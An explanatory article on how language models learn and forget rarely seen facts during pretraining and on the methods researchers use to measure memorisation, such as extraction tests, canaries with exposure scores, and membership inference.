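# Why language models forget rarely seen facts during pretraining, and how memorisation of rare content is measured

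## What does it mean for a language model to learn a fact and then forget it?

A language model is a neural network that, given the beginning of a passage, assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. These probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. The model picks up facts during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text and usually processes most documents only once. Because many of those documents mention that Paris is the capital of France, the model learns to continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

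Models are worse at retaining facts that appear in only a few documents. The model's prediction of such a fact improves a little when it trains on a document containing the fact, then tends to worsen as training continues on other documents. Researchers call this decline forgetting. It is one reason models answer questions about obscure people less accurately than questions about famous ones, and it also affects whether a model can leak a private address or reproduce a page of a copyrighted book.

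### One sentence, one update

Suppose a web page in the training data contains the invented sentence "Maren Tolvik grew up in Hammerfest." Before training, a program splits the text into tokens, the units that the model reads and predicts. Common English words usually get a token of their own, while rare names break into several pieces (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*). "Tolvik" might become "Tol" and "vik", and "Hammerfest" might become "Hammer" and "fest", making the sentence about ten tokens long.

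At each position the model computes a probability for the token that actually follows, using only the tokens before it. Say that after "Maren Tolvik grew up in" it gives "Hammer" a probability of 0.0002, and that after "Hammer" it gives "fest" a probability of 0.5. The whole name then has a probability of 0.0001. Products like this quickly become too small to handle, so researchers add logarithms instead:

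log P(x₁ … xₙ) = log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. With natural logarithms, the town's name has a log-probability of −8.5 − 0.7 = −9.2. The next-token loss, which training is designed to lower, is the negative of this sum, averaged over tokens.

The model processes a whole batch of text, which may hold two million tokens or more, before its weights change. The Tolvik sentence supplies roughly one in 200,000 of those tokens. The training program then calculates the gradient of the average loss, which is the direction of weight change that would alter the loss fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers it. This completes one training step. The learning rate, a setting that developers usually raise at the start of a run and then gradually lower, controls how far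 the weights move.

After the step, the name "Hammerfest" might have a probability of 1.5 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The model would still give a wrong answer if asked where Tolvik grew up, but the log-probability has risen by 0.4, from about −9.2 to −8.8. A few more occurrences (appearances of the fact in the training data) could build on that gain. If there are none and the log-probability falls to −9.1 over the next few thousand steps, about three quarters of the gain is lost. Gradient interference, in which an update made for one text raises the loss on another, causes part of this decline.

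### What the optimiser adds

The rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights is the optimiser. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced the method on which most language models still rely, and Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, altered one part of it to produce AdamW. For a single weight *w* with gradient *g*, and leaving out some small corrections, a step of AdamW looks like this:

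- m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
- v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
- w ← w − α · m/√v − αλw

Here α is the learning rate, and *m* is a running average of recent gradients, or momentum. With β₁ at its usual value of 0.9, a new gradient enters the average at a tenth of its size and then shrinks by a tenth each step. The Tolvik sentence's gradient therefore changes the weights gradually. Ignoring rescaling, about two thirds of the change happens within ten steps and nine tenths within 22.

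Dividing by √v rescales the step, so a weight whose gradients are usually large moves no further than one whose gradients are usually small. Kingma and Ba show that this limits each weight's movement per step to roughly the learning rate, however surprising the text in the batch is. The exception is a weight whose gradient was zero at every earlier step, which can move about three times the learning rate at their default settings.

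The last term is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and λ at 0.1, every weight loses 0.003% of its size per step. Without gradient updates to offset this, weights would shrink by about a quarter over 10,000 steps, so weight decay could in principle weaken anything the model has learned that later text does not reinforce.

*Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists only variants of Adam, AdamW and a newer optimiser called Muon among the highest-scoring language models whose developers disclosed their optimiser. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models that have switched to Muon. Findings about forgetting under Adam or AdamW may not carry over unchanged to models trained with Muon.

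### Models with a public training history

To study forgetting, researchers need to know when a model saw a text during training, and the developers of the leading commercial models generally do not publish this. Much of the evidence therefore comes from models whose developers have released the training data as well as the weights.

- **Pythia.** Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, released 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, trained on public text in a fixed order.
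- **OLMo.** Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024), in *OLMo*, trained models with 1 and 7 billion weights on at least 2 trillion tokens, and published enough for others to reconstruct every batch.
- **Hubble.** Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights in pairs, one on ordinary text and the other on the same text with chosen passages inserted.

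OLMo is now a series of models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes models with up to 32 billion weights, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. That is closer to commercial practice than Pythia's 300 billion tokens or Hubble's maximum of 500 billion, though Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion, according to Wei and colleagues.

These releases also include checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Biderman and colleagues saved 154 for each Pythia model, so a researcher can compare the log-probability of a sentence shortly before the model trains on it, shortly after, and at the end of the run. Each Pythia batch holds 2,097,152 tokens and the full run takes 143,000 steps, so a fact that occurs only at step 1,000 must survive 142,000 further updates to remain in the final model. The last first-stage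 checkpoint that *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists for Olmo 3 is at step 1,413,814.

### The long tail

Most facts are rare. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) provides a version of English Wikipedia that records which entities (people, places, organisations and other named things) each passage mentions. The following breakdown sorts these entities by the number of hyperlinks that point to them.

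| Hyperlinks to the entity | Entities | Share of entities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 993,000 | 23% |
| 2–10 | 2.2 million | 51% |
| 11–100 | 967,000 | 22% |
| 101–1,000 | 141,000 | 3% |
| More than 1,000 | 13,000 | 0.3% |

Roughly three quarters of these entities have ten links or fewer. Even countries are mentioned unevenly. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training data of an OLMo 2 model and found that a few, such as the United States and France, appear very often, while the vast majority appear far less. The long tail is the large set of facts that each occur only a few times.

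Badhe and colleagues observe that the tail has no agreed cut-off. What counts as rare also depends on the counting method. Counting hyperlinks understates how often Wikipedia mentions an entity, because its guidelines recommend linking an entity only the first time an article names it. Counting mentions of a person can overstate how often a particular fact about them appears. Ten pages might mention Maren Tolvik and only one include where she grew up, so the tail of facts is longer than the tail of names.

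Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, come closer to measuring how often a fact appears by counting the sentences that name both things it connects, such as an aircraft and its manufacturer. The method is rough because it counts sentences that name both without stating the connection, and it misses sentences such as "She grew up in Hammerfest", where a pronoun replaces the name. Gottesman and colleagues use software that links pronouns and descriptions to the entity they refer to. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes how often an entity appears under any name from how often it appears under one particular name, since a famous person may have an obscure nickname.

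An entity's count in a reference database is a poor substitute for its count in the training data. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compared counts in the database Wikidata with counts in Dolma, the text collection used to train OLMo, and found a correlation of only 0.29 on a logarithmic scale.

### Three things a model may retain

"The model remembers the Tolvik page" can mean several things, and the evidence for each differs.

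Learning a fact may mean that the model can use it. For example, when asked in new words which town Tolvik comes from, the model answers "Hammerfest". Christoph and colleagues test for this by writing one statement for each candidate answer ("The capital of Uganda is Kampala", "The capital of Uganda is Berlin") and checking whether the model gives the true one the highest log-probability. This is easier than producing the answer unaided, because the true statement only has to score higher than the listed alternatives.

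It may instead mean that the model can repeat a text word for word when given the opening. The text need not contain a fact; it could be a poem, a licence notice or a password. A model may correctly answer where Tolvik grew up but be unable to reproduce any page about her. It may also be able to recite a page about her and still fail to answer a question about it.

The weakest form of retention is a statistical trace, where the model gives the text a slightly higher log-probability than it would have without training on it. The rise from 1 to 1.5 in 10,000 is an example. Such a trace is no use for getting an answer from the model, but it may help someone test whether the page was in the training data, which is called membership inference.

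Hubble is unusual because all three can be studied in the same models. Wei and colleagues inserted book passages, biographies and benchmark questions, and randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times (smaller collections used fewer of these levels). Some sentences are easy to predict even if the model was never trained on them, but with random assignment and enough texts, a consistent difference between the inserted texts and those left out must come from the insertion. For some sentences, they inserted only one of two versions with the same meaning, which makes it possible to separate memory of the wording from memory of the content.

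### Forgetting before language models, and within a single run

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one. Once it had learned them all, they trained it on the 17 that include a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts that correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of new training, to 1% after five more, and to none by the fifteenth. The network stored everything in one shared set of weights, so adjusting them for the new sums ruined the old answers. French adds that this sharing also lets networks generalise, so one cannot simply remove it.

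This abrupt loss became known as catastrophic forgetting. The term now usually refers to forgetting that happens when the task or the data changes, for instance when developers train a general model further on medical records alone. Later researchers found, however, that networks which had apparently lost everything could often relearn it very quickly. Cao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Retentive or Forgetful?*, report that pretraining makes otherwise forgetful language models retentive.

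A pretraining run usually has no such break, at least within its main stage. Developers shuffle the documents, so early and late batches contain much the same mixture, and McCloskey and Cohen found that a network could learn two conflicting lists if the items were mixed together. This mixing helps with common facts, such as those about Paris, because they recur in batch after batch, but it doesn't help with a fact that occurs only once. After that occurrence, the model trains only on other material, much as the network trained on the sums with two after the sums with one, although the later documents are far more varied and most are unrelated to the fact.

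Forgetting is also easy to miss because the model as a whole keeps improving. In *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 490 million tokens of web text, then measured its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on samples from each part of the run. The model predicted the early text about as well as the late text. Repeating some earlier examples during training lowered the average perplexity from 304 to 281. They take this as indirect evidence of forgetting, though the repetition might have helped even if the model had forgotten nothing.

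In a second experiment, they trained a smaller model on one collection of text and then on another of a similar kind. Perplexity on the first collection kept falling after the switch. But the model's ability to produce names from context dropped at the switch for names that were common in the first collection and rare in the second, and it recovered only slowly. This is good evidence that average perplexity can improve while a model loses specific facts. It is weaker evidence about forgetting within a single shuffled run, because the data changed mildly and the researchers chose names that the change would affect. Injection experiments, which insert chosen texts at known steps and then track their log-probability, come closer to isolating forgetting within a single run.

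## How much does accuracy depend on how often a fact appeared in training?

Language models answer factual questions more accurately when their training data contains more relevant documents. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured this in BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights. It answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when its training data contained around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when the data contained around 10,000.

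### Counting the documents behind a question

Kandpal and colleagues obtained these counts by running entity-linking software, which matches names in a text to entries in a database, over 2.1 terabytes of training data. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. Many such documents do not say where Dante was born. They read one relevant document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% had some useful information. A count of ten may therefore include only three or four documents that give the fact.

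Across the full range of questions, the number of documents that mention Dante alone, or Florence alone, also predicts accuracy. But this relationship disappears among questions whose two names appear together in fewer than five documents, so in the long tail accuracy depends on how often the names appear together. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* reports that the 12-billion-weight Pythia model's accuracy rises with how often an entity appears under any name and, more weakly, with how often it appears under the name used in the question.

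Harder questions do not explain why language models are less accurate on rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that people who could read the relevant Wikipedia text were most accurate on the rare facts, and language models given the right passage showed the same trend. Rare facts could still be harder to memorise for reasons other than frequency, such as names that break into many tokens.

The researchers then tested whether having more relevant documents in the training data causes higher accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a large collection of English web text and picked 100 questions from each frequency band. They deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of the collection, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had lost many documents. Accuracy barely changed on questions that had lost only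 a few, because the first model had already answered them badly. The experiment is good evidence that relevant documents improve accuracy on common facts, but it provides little information about rare ones.

### A forecast that later models overtook

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts well. They took questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted the accuracy of BLOOM models against the logarithm of their size. The points lay close to a straight line (R² = 0.98). Extending the line to human accuracy gave a size of more than 10¹⁸ weights, several million times that of the largest BLOOM. Elsewhere they give 10¹⁵ as an example and note that the figure changes with the model family and the set of questions.

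They did not expect more data to help much either. Questions ranked similarly by number of relevant documents across five large text collections, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so adding another collection would mostly add documents about the same popular facts. Retrieval looked more promising. When a keyword search supplied three Wikipedia paragraphs along with the question, accuracy improved at every frequency, especially for rare facts, though the search worked slightly less well on them.

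Models with around a trillion weights now recall many obscure facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about facts on which two sources disagree, written from web pages that a standard quality filter would discard. The three strongest models, Kimi-K3, Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.5, failed outright on only 2–3% of the questions and gave both accounts about half the time. Answers that gave both accounts were more common when more documents supported the less popular one.

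These failure rates cannot be compared directly with the 2023 forecast. Either account was enough to avoid a failure, and the reviewers kept only facts that they could also confirm in authoritative sources such as Wikipedia. A fact that is rare among discarded web pages may be common elsewhere. For example, one sample question asks for Mother Teresa's date of birth. The comparison between models is more informative, because all the models were tested on the same questions. Within the Qwen3.5 family, outright failures fell from 81% for the model with 2 billion weights to 8.5% for the one with 397 billion.

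A newer forecast is far lower, but still large. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored the references for accuracy and relevance. They then fitted a curve to the results of 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion weights:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of weights in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a function that converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. The curve accounts for 60% of the variation in scores. With these coefficients, a tenfold increase in model size raises the score as much as a 1,600-fold increase in the number of works.

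DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion weights to score 0.90 on the rarer topic, although their published coefficients imply a figure closer to 33 trillion. The low score may partly reflect a harder task, because a topic with 32 works offers few correct references to choose from. The researchers had no access to the training data, and they acknowledge that the number of works is an indirect measure of how often a topic appears in it.

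The forecast of 10¹⁸ came from one family of models that shared a training recipe, so it estimated only the effect of size. Developers have since changed much besides size, and training data has grown from hundreds of billions of tokens to many trillions. But accuracy still depends on frequency. In 37 of the 38 models that Smith and colleagues tested, scores rose with the number of works on the topic.

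### Facts gained and lost between checkpoints

A model that gets a fact wrong at the end of training may never have learned it, or may have learned it and then forgotten it. LMEnt, the annotated version of Wikipedia described in the previous section, lets researchers follow learning during training. Gottesman and colleagues trained 12 models with 170 million to 1 billion weights on it and recorded which passages each model processed at each step.

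One study counted the passages that mention both the subject and the answer of each question in PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure entities. This count tracked accuracy better than mentions of either one alone, and better than Wikipedia page views, a common stand-in for popularity. Larger models did better when the subject and answer shared at least 100 passages, but hardly better when they shared fewer. Larger BLOOM models did improve on rare facts, though they covered a much wider range of sizes.

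They then tested a model with 1 billion weights every 20,000 training steps. They called a fact learned if the model got it wrong at one test and right at the next, and forgotten if the reverse happened. For each interval, they included only facts whose subject and answer had appeared together during those 20,000 steps, and grouped them by how often they had done so.

The model learned more frequent facts more often, as expected, but it also forgot them more often. Forgetting was 5.2% in the group with more than 1,000 joint appearances. The model learned 8% of the facts with one to ten joint appearances. Learning was highest in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was lowest.

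Part of this result follows from the definitions. A model can only forget facts it previously answered correctly, and it answers more of the frequent ones correctly, so it has more of those to forget. A model can also guess some rare answers. If it has learned which surnames are common in Poland, it may name the right country for a person it has hardly encountered. Gottesman and colleagues suggest that timing and wording matter as well. For very frequent facts, correct answers were associated with passages that named both entities instead of using a pronoun or description. They found no such difference for facts that appeared one to ten times.

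The forgetting in this experiment also differs from the case of Maren Tolvik, whose home town appears only once, because the model forgot facts during periods when they were still appearing in the training data. The result shows that repetition does not guarantee retention, but it does not measure how quickly a model forgets a fact after the repetition stops.

### Errors that perfect memory would not prevent

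Models can make some errors on rare facts without having forgotten anything. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that, under certain conditions, a model must generate false statements at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

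The argument uses an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern someone whose birthday appears only once, perhaps in an obituary. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that one more statement from the same source would concern someone whose birthday has not appeared is 20%, the share of statements that have appeared exactly once. Many single appearances are a sign that the data has left out many other people.

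Now ask the model for birthdays, choosing people as often as the source mentions them. About a fifth of the questions will concern people whose birthdays were absent from the training data. A model that imitates its training text will usually give a date for them, because the text usually gives dates, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. With at least 99% probability, the error rate satisfies:

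error ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this example *s*, the share seen once, is 20%. *E*, the number of possible wrong answers to each question, is 364, and *N*, the number of training examples, is 100 million. The two middle terms come to about 0.5% and 1.5%, so the model must answer at least 18% of the questions wrongly, less δ. With only a million examples and the same *s*, that minimum would drop to about 8%, less δ.

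The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. Here it covers the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1 in 364, and it equals the difference between their total probability under the model and how often they occur in the source. Kalai and colleagues show that if the two differ, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower its training loss, so pretraining should keep δ small. Later training can make δ large, for example by rewarding the model for admitting ignorance. The bound then no longer guarantees errors, since a model that always replies "I don't know" makes none.

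The facts must also be arbitrary, so that nothing else in the data helps to predict them. Birthdays fit this condition well, but sums do not, because a model can learn the rule for addition. Many facts fall in between. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) drops Kalai and Vempala's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If the data makes some unseen statements plausible, a model that generates them will sometimes be right. In the paper's experiments on materials science and gene regulation, models made more correct predictions about cases outside the training data when a larger share of the facts in that data appeared only once.

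The remaining assumptions, that the training data contains no errors and that each fact can be written in only one way, are also idealised. Kalai and colleagues say that relaxing them would probably raise the error rate. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the original bound in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* and found that the strength of the relationship varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. They therefore treat it as a qualitative guide and do not use it to predict exact error rates.

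The guaranteed errors concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The facts seen once serve only to estimate how many such people there are. A model that remembered all 100 million statements perfectly would still be subject to the bound. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to the share of facts seen once, so the argument does not require it to forget anything.

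Forgetting would add to these errors. Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with no relevant documents, so most of the failures they recorded probably concern facts that did appear in the training data. The bound explains those failures only where none of the counted documents gave the answer. Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear several times, and gave references to published articles as an example, but Smith and colleagues found many errors in such references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, and forgetting is another.

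### What frequency alone cannot settle

Badhe and colleagues list four stages at which rare knowledge can go missing. During pretraining, rare facts produce few gradients, and later updates can overwrite what the model learned from them. Within the network, the representation of a rare fact may overlap with those of common ones. Training after pretraining can teach the model to avoid obscure questions. When the model generates text, common settings exclude unlikely tokens, which may include the correct one. Each of these would lower accuracy on rare facts, so a curve of accuracy against frequency cannot show how much each contributes, or whether a missing fact is gone or only hard to recall.

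Frequency counts also leave out timing. A fact that appears ten times in the first thousand steps has the same count as one whose ten appearances are spread over the whole run, although the model has had far longer to forget the first fact. Scoring answers as right or wrong misses smaller changes in the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

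## How do researchers measure whether a model has memorised a text?

The most direct test of memorisation is to give a model the opening of a text from its training data and check whether it produces the rest. More sensitive tests measure any rise in the probability the model assigns to the text, which can occur even if the model never reproduces it. A good model can also predict some texts that were not in its training data, which makes the results of all these tests harder to interpret.

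### Reproducing a text word for word

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a text as extractable with k tokens of context, or k-extractable, if the model reproduces it exactly when given the k tokens that precede it in the training data. The model uses greedy decoding, which means it always picks the most likely next token. For example, if a training document contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

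Researchers can run the test with only the model's output and the training text, which they need to write the prompt and check the answer. Carlini and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo models, which were trained on a public dataset called the Pile, and required an exact match over 50 tokens, or about 25 words. Their sample had an unusually large share of long and heavily repeated texts, so their rates do not describe the training data as a whole. The largest model, with 6 billion weights, reproduced 33% of the sample when given a 50-token prompt and 65% when given a 450-token prompt, so a model that seems to have forgotten a text may still reproduce it when given a longer prompt.

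The test is also all-or-nothing, so a model that gets 49 of the 50 tokens right fails, just like one that gets none. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) gives partial credit with a memorisation score, the share of the next 32 tokens that match. But the score compares tokens position by position, so one extra word near the start can misalign everything after it.

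### Trying more than once

Greedy decoding, which always picks the model's top-ranked token, can miss a text that the model is quite likely to produce. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. Greedy decoding matched the first 36 tokens of a 50-token continuation, but the model ranked the correct next token second, so the output diverged and never returned to the original text. When the model instead drew each token at random from its 40 most likely candidates, in proportion to their probabilities, it had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole continuation, which means someone repeating the prompt would need about six attempts on average.

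Hayes and colleagues therefore measure how likely a text is to appear at least once in *n* attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a probability *p* of 0.001 of reproducing a text in one attempt, a single test will almost never reproduce it, but 1,000 attempts have about a 63% chance of doing so at least once. Researchers can calculate *p* without generating any continuations by using the model's token probabilities for the true text. This takes one pass but requires access to those probabilities.

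Greedy decoding and repeated sampling can give very different results. On 10,000 Enron emails from the Pile, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, while repeated sampling could extract up to 9.04%. Sampling cannot extract more because it chooses each token from only the 40 most likely candidates, so it cannot produce any text that contains a less likely token.

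Greedy decoding gives a higher memorisation rate than repeated sampling when the number of attempts is small. Hayes and colleagues found that if a text counts as memorised only when it has at least a 50% chance of appearing, sampling needs more than 17 attempts to match the greedy rate. The choice of method can also change which model appears to have memorised more. Pythia 1B had memorised more of the emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B when measured by greedy decoding, but less when measured by repeated sampling.

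### Separating memory from predictability

A model can also complete a text correctly because the text is easy to guess. Carlini and colleagues checked for this by giving their prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different collection. It completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of GPT-2's successes were number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

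Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) turn this kind of check into a formal test in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They gave the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 model the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, dated 2021 to 2023, and of another 5,000 from 2024, after the training data ended. The model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages, against a false-positive rate of 1.84%, estimated from the 2024 passages. For 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single 2024 passage, which turned out to have been in the training data.

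To judge an individual text, the researchers compare its probability with those of *N* similar texts that the model has not seen:

p-value = (1 + number of unseen texts that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

Suppose four of 999 unseen texts score at least as high as the text in question. The p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. An unseen text of the same kind would score this high at most 0.5% of the time, so memorisation is a better explanation. A text that fails the test may still be memorised, because a different prompt might lead the model to reproduce it.

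This comparison also helps identify prompts that give the answer away. One earlier method searches for a short prompt that makes the model produce a chosen sentence, and counts success as a sign of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues used it to make Llama 2 13B produce a famous quotation by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They then made the same model produce a remark that it could not have memorised, because the basketball player Jalen Brunson made it in 2026, years after the model was trained.

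A very small probability of generating a passage can be evidence of memorisation if unseen text has even lower probabilities. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, with a newer book by the same author. After they removed quotations from older sources, no 50-token passage of the newer book had a probability above about 10⁻²¹. Passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* had higher probabilities than that. But a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to obtain, and only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts.

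Cooper and colleagues conclude that a text should count as extractable only if it passes the comparison and someone could realistically get it out of the model. The 68.5% figure is less reliable than the Wikipedia results because it depends on one newer book being as predictable as the older one.

### Planting a secret

Researchers who control the training data can create their own comparison texts. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added artificial secrets called canaries, such as "The random number is 281265017", to the training data. They drew the number at random from a billion possibilities, so a model that had not trained on the sentence would not be expected to give it a higher probability than the same sentence with a different number.

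They ranked all the possible secrets by the probability the model gave them, and defined the exposure score as:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the canary)

With 1,000,000 possible secrets, a canary that ranks first scores 19.9 and one that ranks 1,000th scores about 10. The score rises by one point each time the rank halves. A canary that the model has not learned at all typically ranks near the middle, which gives a score of about 1. The highest possible score depends on the number of possible secrets, so scores from studies with different kinds of canary are not directly comparable.

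A phrase's raw probability depends on how natural the phrase is, as well as on whether the model has memorised it. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a model should assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if it trained only on the second phrase. Ranking avoids this problem by comparing canaries that share a format and differ only in their random part, so they are equally natural.

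In one experiment, a small network trained on financial news ranked the canary above first among the billion candidates. The canary was about 15 times as likely as the runner-up, which differed by one digit. But greedy decoding would not have produced the canary, because the model's most likely first digit was 0 and the canary starts with 2. A high exposure score shows that training on a secret has strongly affected the model's probabilities. An attacker with access to those probabilities could exploit this, but an ordinary user might never see the secret.

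Ranking a billion candidates is slow, so researchers often estimate the score from a random sample. If none of 1,000 sampled secrets ranks above the canary, the canary's score is probably around 10 or higher, but researchers can't tell from the sample how much higher. To estimate higher scores, Carlini and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the sampled log-probabilities and extend it.

They also used the score to observe forgetting. They placed a canary near the start of the data, trained the network on that data repeatedly in the same order, and estimated the exposure score after every batch. The score jumped each time the network trained on the canary and then generally fell until the network reached the canary again.

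A canary is a poor stand-in for some facts because nothing else in the training data helps a model predict a random number, whereas other pages about Norway might help it guess that Maren Tolvik grew up in Hammerfest. Researchers also cannot use the method on a model that someone else has trained, unless its developers planted canaries and disclosed them.

### Testing whether a text was in the training data

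Membership inference tries to tell members (texts in the training data) from non-members. The simplest version uses the model's loss on the text, on the reasoning that models usually predict their training data better than other text. Clichés have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them, so a common refinement subtracts the loss from that of a second, reference model:

score = loss of reference model − loss of tested model

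If the tested model has a loss of 2.1 per token on the Tolvik page and the reference model has a loss of 2.4, the score is 0.3. A higher score suggests the tested model has an advantage on this page. The comparison works best if the reference model trained on similar data that did not include the page. This is hard to arrange because most developers collect text from the same web.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five such methods on the Pythia models in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* and found that most did little better than guessing. On Wikipedia articles, with the 12-billion-weight model, the reference method scored a randomly chosen member higher than a randomly chosen non-member 57.9% of the time, compared with 51.6% for loss alone and 50% for guessing.

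Duan and colleagues' results suggest two explanations. A single pass through a huge collection may leave little trace of any one document. The researchers note that texts from recent training steps were noticeably easier to detect, as one would expect if the trace fades. Members and non-members may also be too alike. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia articles also appeared somewhere in the training data.

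An average over all texts can hide a serious leak, because a test might be useless for most people's records but identify a few with near certainty. Researchers therefore also report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. They set the cut-off so that the test wrongly flags, say, 1% of non-members, then measure the percentage of members it flags, which would also be 1% under random guessing.

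Even a good result on this measure can mislead if members are rare. Suppose an investigator checks 10,000 documents, of which 100 are members, with a test that catches 40% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. It will flag 40 members and 99 non-members, so most of the documents it flags will be non-members.

Membership inference is also sensitive to small changes in wording. When Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in a training text with a random one, the tests usually classified the altered text as a non-member.

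### How dates can fake success

To evaluate a membership test, researchers need texts they know the model did not train on. If the training data is secret, an easy choice is anything published after the model's training ended. But newer text mentions new people, events and products, so a test may succeed by detecting when a text was written.

Duan and colleagues showed this by replacing their non-members with Wikipedia articles created from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the members. The reference method's success rate rose from 57.9% to 79.6%, although the model and the method had not changed.

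In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried to identify members without using the model. They used WikiMIA, a common test set whose members date from before 2017 and whose non-members date from 2023 or later. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a simple classifier that looked only at which words a text contained identified 94.7% of members, while the best published attack, which did use a model, identified 43.2%. Just checking whether the latest date mentioned in a text fell before 2023 identified 52.3%.

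Narrowing the gap does not fully solve the problem. Das and colleagues found that scientific papers posted in March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a label used for submissions to a particular conference. GPT-4 came out that March, and the conference's deadline was the same month. According to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025), an updated test set called WikiMIA-24 probably has the same flaw as the original.

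Cooper and colleagues also separate the passages in their Wikipedia comparison by date. If passages from 2024 are harder to predict because they are newer, the comparison will underestimate how much of the older text the model could have guessed. They recommend matching the two groups as closely as possible but acknowledge that a perfect match is not always available.

Random selection avoids the problem and, with enough computing power, also permits stronger tests. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) applies LiRA, a method that compares a model's loss on a text with the losses of reference models, some trained on the text and some not. Using 128 reference models, the researchers showed that membership inference can succeed on pretrained language models. The weak results of Duan and colleagues are therefore partly due to the limits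 of tests that use little computing power.

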